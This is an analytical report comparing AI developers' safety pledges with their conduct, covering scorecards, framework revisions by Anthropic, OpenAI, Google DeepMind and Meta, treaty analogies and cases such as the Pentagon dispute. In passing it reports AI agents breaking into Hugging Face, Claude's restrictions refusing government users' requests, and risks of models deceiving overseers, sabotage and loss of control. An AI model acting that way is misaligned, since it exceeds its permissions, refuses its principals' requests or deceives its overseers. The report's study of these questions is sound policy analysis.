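| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

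Every company reserved the right to revise its framework, but a quarter of them set no conditions for halting a release. The central elements of the Seoul text are thresholds, halting deployment and halting development, and only six frameworks contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By that test, 30% of the signers had delivered what they promised by the end of 2025, compared with 60% if we only count documents. METR's table covers what the companies put in writing, but not whether they would honour it.

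*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the same number of frameworks, concluded that their vague wording made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept their commitments. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the median was about 18%. Some of the shortfall may reflect the difficulty of a young science, but not all of it, because at least one competitor was already using each of those better practices.

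### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The index's indicators include whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire.

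Seven outside reviewers, not the institute, assigned the grades. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and from the questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. Each reviewer then graded the companies on the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The reviewers are mostly academics, but one runs a group that advocates AI regulation.

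| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
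| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic received a C+ overall, the highest grade of the nine developers. OpenAI received a C in the institute's table but a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

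Information sharing was the best or joint best area for six of the companies. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people, was the worst or joint worst for all nine. Companies again seem to do better on easy duties than on demanding ones, but the existential safety scores could also mean that nobody knows how to write a convincing control plan. Reviewers called one of Anthropic's plans "sensible but entirely inadequate", a criticism of the state of the field as much as of the company's effort.

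Testing gives a better comparison, because companies do know how to do more of it. The nine companies fell short on parts of risk assessment that take time or give outsiders a say. None had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had independent experts review their safety evaluations. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had used the model broadly for some period.

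The index's assessment of whistleblowing comes closest to comparing promises with conduct, as the reviewers had news reports and legal complaints as well as company documents. They judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their own policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. The reviewers also objected that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened earlier promises to pause.

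### When silence counts as a breach

A low score can mean that a company did little or that it published little. For example, a company that meets 24 of the 30 White House indicators but documents only two-thirds of them would score 16, the same as a company that meets only 16 and documents them all. Both would score 53%, close to the real average, and nobody outside the companies could tell which was safer.

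Protection of model weights shows how far this can distort the result. Wang and colleagues gave companies an average of 17% for it, while METR found a commitment to it in 11 of 12 frameworks, or 92%. The Future of Life Institute did not grade spending on it because companies rarely disclose what they do. The 17% measures public evidence of security and the 92% measures promises of it, but neither measures how hard the weights are to steal. Companies also have good security reasons not to describe their protections, so the 17% is weak evidence that they are neglecting their weights.

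A company that discloses nothing about a commitment may still have kept it. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. The commitments also applied only to future models more powerful than the industry's best at the time or, for companies that signed in September, more powerful than their own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not it passed that threshold. They defend using public evidence because the companies made their promises publicly and have said they support transparency. That is a fair standard for accountability, but a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments.

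### When a document counts as conduct

Publication can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children under the White House commitments because it worked with two child-protection organisations. They noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit any constructive step and ignore conduct that contradicted it. This made the scoring consistent but allowed a company to earn the point while making the problem worse.

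The Future of Life Institute's record on the Seoul commitments has a similar weakness. The previous edition of its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", citing the company's own survey response. In 2026 xAI did not answer the survey, and its status dropped to "in progress", though the framework may have been implemented as fully as before. Reviewers thought xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

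Sources can disagree even about whether a company has published a framework. In 2025 the institute listed Z.ai's framework as published, but in 2026 it listed the framework as unpublished, as METR had in December 2025. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Human rights researchers would not accept a government's word that it had stopped torturing people, but they usually have other witnesses to ask.

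Companies lose points for practices they don't disclose and gain points for documents that no one has verified. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out, especially since a company with a large policy staff will lose fewer points for nondisclosure and gain more from unverified documents.

### Standards that change between editions

Grades may fall from one year to the next because the graders have become stricter, a problem Fariss identified in human rights reports. The Future of Life Institute has added two indicators to its scorecard since the previous edition, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Over the same period, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C and xAI from a D to an F. Part of xAI's drop probably reflects real events, since reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. But a company that behaved as before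 could also have lost marks on the new indicators, which reviewers could weight as they liked.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its scorecard more drastically, revising the indicators for the first time and deliberately setting a higher standard for what counts as useful disclosure. The newer scores are more meaningful as a result, but the trend is harder to interpret, because a drop between the 2024 and 2025 editions could mean that companies disclosed less or only that the researchers asked for more.

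### Signers and non-signers

None of this shows what the companies would have done without the pledges. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, and they have no scores from before anyone signed. They looked for evidence from the start of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did six months before the first signing, or, in Apple's case, a year and a half before it signed. This is a reasonable way to measure compliance, but it can't measure effectiveness. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they do.

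The index includes two companies that did not sign at Seoul, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The seven signers average 1.45 and these two average 0.67, but three of the signers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks when they signed. The other four signers average 0.80. With only four signers and two non-signers, the remaining gap of 0.13 is too small to be meaningful, and the index also gives some credit simply for signing. Z.ai and Alibaba are perhaps the fairest comparison, since both are Chinese developers under the same laws. Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.88, and Alibaba, which did not, scored 0.87.

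The two groups differ slightly more in whether they have published a framework. Of the four signers that had no framework when they signed, Meta and xAI have since published one, while neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has. That would fit a pledge that leads companies to publish documents without changing their practices much, but a single company publishing or withdrawing a framework would change the comparison greatly.

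Alibaba and DeepSeek have also made a pledge, as two of the first signers of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that these commitments closely resemble the Seoul text, with similar promises on red-teaming and transparency. If both pledges worked equally well, comparing these two companies with the Seoul signers would show no difference.

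None of China's three Seoul signers had fulfilled the commitment when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reviewed them. But by then Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that had not signed at Seoul, had published a detailed framework and results from its tests for frontier risks.

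## How developers have revised their own safety frameworks

Scorecards are based on the version of a company's safety framework in force at the time of scoring, and companies revise these frameworks themselves. Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework by July 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each replaced theirs at least once. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index accused leading developers of "moving the goalposts". Anyone can check that accusation by comparing the old versions with the new ones.

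### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, at each threshold. The policy defined the second and third levels (ASL-2 and ASL-3) in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would pause until the safeguards were adequate. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

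Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any rival that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was unconditional.

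Before issuing the October 2024 version, Anthropic conducted a review and found that it had not fully kept its own rules. Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapses on its page of policy updates. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. The old rules also required a margin so that tests would give warning well before a larger model crossed a threshold. Tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and the new version dropped it. Anthropic said that the short interval had rushed its testers and that nobody yet knew how to calculate such a margin reliably. Both explanations are plausible and the lapses were small, but in each case Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rule. The new version also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

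Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, which they could do more easily by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use that month.

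### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework removed the pledge to pause. The company now separates its own plans, which it intends to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Protection against theft by the most capable states, for instance, moved from the commitments to the recommendations. The revision weakened Anthropic's promises about future safeguards, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard already in use.

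Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the previous version of its framework, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The new version, published two weeks later, kept only a higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February, although by its own judgement the old rule did not yet require one.

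The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. Outsiders must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions.

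Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, chief executive Dario Amodei and the board unanimously approved the 2026 rewrite.

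Anthropic had published four more versions by July 2026, and not all of them loosened the policy. In April, it let the trust demand an outside review and veto the reviewers. In July, it promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but it no longer shares fully unredacted reports with every regular-clearance staff member and instead set a minimum of 200 readers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also narrowed the research threshold. Anthropic does not count it as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant.

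*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's plan for meeting the threshold includes logging all critical development work and running ambitious security research, but it does not commit the company to the level of security it recommends to the industry for the same threshold.

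### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop one further only if that risk was high or lower. An internal safety group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them.

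OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, kept only the two highest capability levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level needed adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also needed them during development. OpenAI had not yet determined which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, and it still promised to halt development of any such model until it had. Its leaders also still had the final say.

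OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's list of risk areas and added AI that improves itself. According to Fortune (2025), critics complained that testing a model's ability to spread disinformation had become voluntary. OpenAI also promised to describe its safeguards in more detail in separate reports.

The most disputed change was a clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

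These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it barely specifies how much assurance OpenAI needs before going ahead. This looseness matters as much, because OpenAI may never need its competitor clause if it can choose how much assurance is enough.

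### Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind would put release or development on hold, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready. In the second version, published in February 2025, the company's response to such a model "may" include a hold, and internal councils review the response. That version also presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Google might not adopt if others did not.

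Google also expanded its framework substantially. The second version addressed the risk that a model might deceive its overseers. The third version, released in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had one of the plainest rules for stopping: Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic attacks listed in the framework and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a model only gave significant help with such an attack, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. Senior managers made these decisions. In April 2026, Meta replaced the document with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control over AI to the risks covered and introduced public safety reports.

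The word "uniquely" could work much like a competitor clause. Once a rival releases a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model may no longer uniquely enable it.

| Framework | Starting point | How rivals' conduct can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Strong safeguards, or a pause | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if one rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
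| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strong safeguards, or a halt | OpenAI may lower them, but must announce it and stay stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Strong safeguards, some of them recommended to all | Google may not adopt some of them if others do not |
| Meta, February 2025 | A halt for models that uniquely enable a catastrophe | A danger that already exists elsewhere may not count |
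| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Existing safeguards and the company's own plans | Anthropic must do more if all relevant rivals do, or if it is clearly ahead |

Before 2026, a clause in Anthropic's framework let the company relax its strict safeguards if a rival fell short. Under the current clause, Anthropic starts from less strict safeguards and must match its rivals only if it has "strong evidence" that all those with highly capable models can make a strong case for the models' safety.

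The difference is largest when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of having adequate safeguards. All four have them 41% of the time, so the old pledge would bind Anthropic at least that often. If Anthropic can get strong evidence about a safe rival only half the time, it has such evidence about all four in less than 3% of cases. This calculation excludes cases in which Anthropic is clearly ahead, when it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

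### How far the goalposts moved

The index's reviewers objected that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened earlier promises to pause. Anthropic's texts clearly support this. Google weakened its promise less when it changed "would" to "may", since even its first version had allowed an alternative to pausing. OpenAI kept its rule for stopping in 2025 but added an exception. Meta's 2025 framework was its first, so any weakening came when Meta replaced it in 2026.

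A company that learns that its tests are poor ought to change them. The accusation that a company changed a rule to avoid breaking it fits best where the company loosened the rule just as it became inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it adopted a six-month testing interval and when it discarded a research threshold. Anthropic's pledge to pause is less clear-cut, because the company gave it up before having to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge.

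The additions are real, but many of them are duties to report. Anthropic dropped a promise to hold models back and added promises to explain why it goes ahead. These are closer to the reporting to committees that human rights treaties require of states, and Creamer and Simmons found better conduct among states that report. But those states report to outside experts who question them, while Anthropic mostly assesses its own work, as Williams and Freund point out, since outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

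### Whether stopping alone makes the world safer

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on all developers collectively, so one careful company cannot remove it by pausing. If that company paused while others carried on with weak protections, Anthropic argues, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace of development and those that had paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

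Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the rewrite. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but its models had entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards Anthropic might need at higher levels were beyond any one company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the undefined higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's intent.

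Williams and Freund describe another reason for the rewrite, which Holden Karnofsky, who led it, has also discussed. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could have forced a very costly response. Removing that penalty should make Anthropic more honest in its risk assessments. Similarly, in the signing game, a penalty deters cheating only if the party cannot also control the evidence.

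The company has kept to this position. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it conceded in June 2026 that a lone pause would be easier to arrange than a joint one, but argued that pausing alone would mostly give the lead to companies that continued. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei still wanted companies to slow down together under new laws, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's policy also allows it to pause when no commitment requires it to. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that it paused the general release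 of new advanced models at the end of November.

Every developer can make the collective-action argument, and if all of them rely on it, they end up rushing as companies A and B did. The argument also assumes that a pause would not influence anyone. Williams and Freund think it might, because a company that gave up revenue would send a credible signal of danger and could push others to act. A company that reported high risk while justifying release would not have the same effect.

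Williams and Freund also worry that rivals that copied Anthropic's framework may cite the rewrite to justify weakening their own, without copying the new reports. They say some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe its pledge was firmer than it was. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for it. Overall, though, they came to view the rewrite favourably, because they preferred honesty about limits to a promise that nobody would keep.

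Other critics were not persuaded. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its decision to drop the pause pledge, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The texts support the organisers' point that Anthropic dropped the pledge, but they do not establish whether it is less safe than its rivals. Anthropic still ranked first on the index's grades.

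### How states loosen a treaty

States can also lawfully loosen their treaty commitments, but under tighter rules. A state normally has to enter a reservation when it joins a treaty, before it knows which duties will prove awkward. An AI developer can wait until a test result is due before loosening its safety framework.

A derogation is the temporary suspension of some duties in an emergency. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the emergency must threaten the life of the nation and the government must proclaim it officially. The government may suspend duties only as far as the crisis strictly requires, and must immediately tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why. It must also tell them when the suspension ends. OpenAI's clause has similar conditions on proof and publicity, but no time limit.

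The larger difference is that a competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards because of a rival's conduct, whereas other states' abuses do not entitle a government to derogate from a human rights treaty. The general law of treaties does let a party suspend an agreement after another party's serious breach. That rule suits trade agreements, but it does not apply to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. A competitor clause therefore applies a remedy suited to trade to a promise about public safety.

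Withdrawal is the bluntest way to change a commitment, but the ICCPR does not provide for it, and the UN did not accept North Korea's attempt to leave in 1997. Trinidad and Tobago came closest to what AI developers do when they revise their safety frameworks. In 1998 it left the ICCPR's individual complaints procedure and rejoined at once with a reservation that excluded complaints from prisoners on death row. The treaty's committee rejected the reservation the following year, whereas no committee can reject a change to a safety framework. Trinidad and Tobago left the procedure for good in 2000.

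Democracies appear to use these exits more than the worst governments do, since a dictatorship that intends to ignore a treaty has little use for an exception. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss studied derogations from 1976 to 2007 and found in 2011 that stable democracies and countries with strong courts were the most likely to derogate. They argued that these governments need legal cover because their voters and judges might otherwise punish them. Eric Neumayer had found in 2007 that liberal democracies also entered more reservations than other states did.

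The same may be true of AI developers. Three of the companies whose frameworks include an exception based on rivals' conduct, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also have the highest grades on the index. Reviewers found xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" even though its framework has no such exception. With so few companies, this is only suggestive, but it means an explicit exception is weak evidence of bad faith.

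### Full marks for a smaller promise

An example with invented numbers shows how much rewriting a framework can improve a company's apparent compliance. Suppose a framework contains ten duties, six that the company would carry out anyway and four that require real change. In the first year, the company carries out eight. In the second, it turns the two it missed into recommendations. In the third, it deletes another demanding duty and stops carrying it out.

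| Year | Duties in the text | Duties kept | Compliance with the current text | Compliance with the first text | Demanding duties left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 80% | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 70% | 1 |

Compliance rises to 100% and stays there, while the promise's depth falls by three-quarters. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite looks most like the second year, since the company kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about the future. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect deep promises to weaken in this way wherever nothing enforces them.

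But a demanding promise has little depth in practice if nobody would have kept it. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. Suppose that the old pledge would have required a 12-month pause and that Anthropic had a 5% chance of going through with it. The expected delay is then 0.6 months. If a new promise requires one month of work and has a 90% chance of being kept, the expected figure is 0.9 months. The old pledge would have the higher figure only if the chance of a pause was above 7.5%.

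A pledge can also change a company's behaviour before anyone invokes it. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters against biological and chemical misuse, because it needed them to release its models. It hopes the Roadmap's public goals will exert the same pressure without the threat of a pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record one early success. By January 2027, the company aimed to have an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards that was at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October 2026. However, Anthropic had chosen the goal itself and had expected with "moderate confidence" to reach it.

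## Cases in which an AI pledge was costly to keep

A safety framework records what a developer intends to do, but not what it does when a promise conflicts with its interests. Learning that requires cases in which the company made a dated promise, an event later called on it to act, outsiders could observe what it did, and keeping the promise was visibly against its interests. Six cases since 2023 meet these criteria well enough. The company seems to have fallen short of its promise in three of them and kept it in the other three. A seventh case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, is harder to classify because it is unclear whether any promise applied.

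Such cases can't show how often developers keep their promises, because journalists are much more likely to report a breach than a promise kept quietly. Suppose 100 promises come due and developers keep 80 of them. If journalists report half of the 20 breaches but only one in 20 of the kept promises, readers hear about ten breaches and four kept promises. Judging from those 14 cases, they would put compliance at 29% when it is really 80%.

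### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Keeping this promise would mean giving up a substantial amount of computing power that could otherwise train or run OpenAI's products.

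Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never got this computing power and received far less, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its other research, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024).

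OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. That summer its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This differs from the 2023 announcement, which had presented the 20% as part of setting up the new team, because "safety efforts" could include routine work on products. OpenAI may have kept the broader promise, but it has not published figures that would let anyone check.

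The original wording gives OpenAI a partial defence. One source said the company never settled how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, and OpenAI could also have left most of it until the last year. The promise was therefore not strictly overdue when OpenAI closed the team. But if the company had planned to provide the computing power later, it would have had little reason to dissolve the team that was supposed to use it. The promise also covered a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power, because it was set at a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023, and the total has grown enormously since.

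### Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card

A model card describes a model's abilities and limits and how its developer tested it. Google had promised this kind of public reporting in both the White House commitments and the Seoul text, whose signers were asked to "publicly report model or system capabilities" and limitations. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, called the model Google's "most intelligent AI model". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and one expert on AI governance told Fortune that its information on safety tests was "meager".

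A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate". All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports* repeats Google's explanation that the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback. The company said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the model card once the model was generally available.

Neither pledge set a deadline for the report, so Google can argue that it was late only by its critics' standards. The label "experimental" is a weaker defence, because anyone could use the model for free within days, and if the label were enough, a company could postpone reporting on any model. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, but Google advertised this one as state of the art. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)* ranks it first of the 99 models the research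 group was then tracking. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* therefore argued that the model was "clearly in scope". The dispute lasted for months, and in August British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported.

If Google had finished its safety tests, as it said, keeping the promise would have required little more than writing the six-page model card sooner. In that case, Google seems to have given the promise low priority rather than faced a hard choice. If the tests were unfinished, waiting would have meant giving up as much as three weeks with the leading model on the market, and releasing the model anyway was a more serious failure. Transformer pointed out that without the card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run the tests.

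### xAI's second deadline

xAI answered the Seoul deadline in February 2025 with a draft framework, which applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. The draft promised a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May. That day passed without one, as The Midas Project pointed out. xAI published the final framework on 20 August, 102 days late. In the meantime it had released a new flagship model, Grok 4.

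xAI does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. In its favour, it had set the May deadline itself, and a late document may be better than a hurried one. The final framework also included some numbers, such as a rule that a model may answer no more than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons. But several competitors had published complete frameworks by February. xAI's promise had an exact date and required only some staff time, so this was the clearest breach of the three and probably the easiest to avoid.

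### Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's framework required its ASL-3 safeguards before the company could release a model that would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. After testing Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025, Anthropic had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. It activated the safeguards on 22 May and released the model the same day.

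The safeguards included filters that check users' questions and the model's answers for help with such weapons. In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers had reported that a version of these filters increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. A competitor without these safeguards could offer a similar model more cheaply.

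Anthropic may deserve less credit because, eight days before the activation, it had narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It also had the safeguards ready in time, so the promise caused no visible delay, and outsiders could not inspect most of the security work. But because the result was ambiguous, Anthropic could easily have declared the model below the threshold, and hardly anyone outside the company would have had the evidence to disagree.

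### Anthropic's limits on military use

The most expensive of the six promises limited the US military's use of Claude. Anthropic's contracts barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The company had loosened other terms for national security work but kept these two bans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms.

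Amodei publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data about people's movements and contacts into a picture of anyone's life. Officials had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

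The government carried out the first threat. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. His department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Meanwhile, officials said that xAI and OpenAI had received clearance for classified systems, OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported.

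Anthropic's finance chief estimated in a court filing that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. By September the company said it had already lost billions in business. These are Anthropic's own figures, and large losses helped its case in court. But Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

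Judges have disagreed about whether the penalty was lawful. In August a federal judge struck down one designation as retaliation against a critic, noting that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger (quoted in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

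The appeals court's majority saw the refusal more as a practical risk to the military than as a matter of principle. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation already under way. The majority held that the president and the secretary must balance such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

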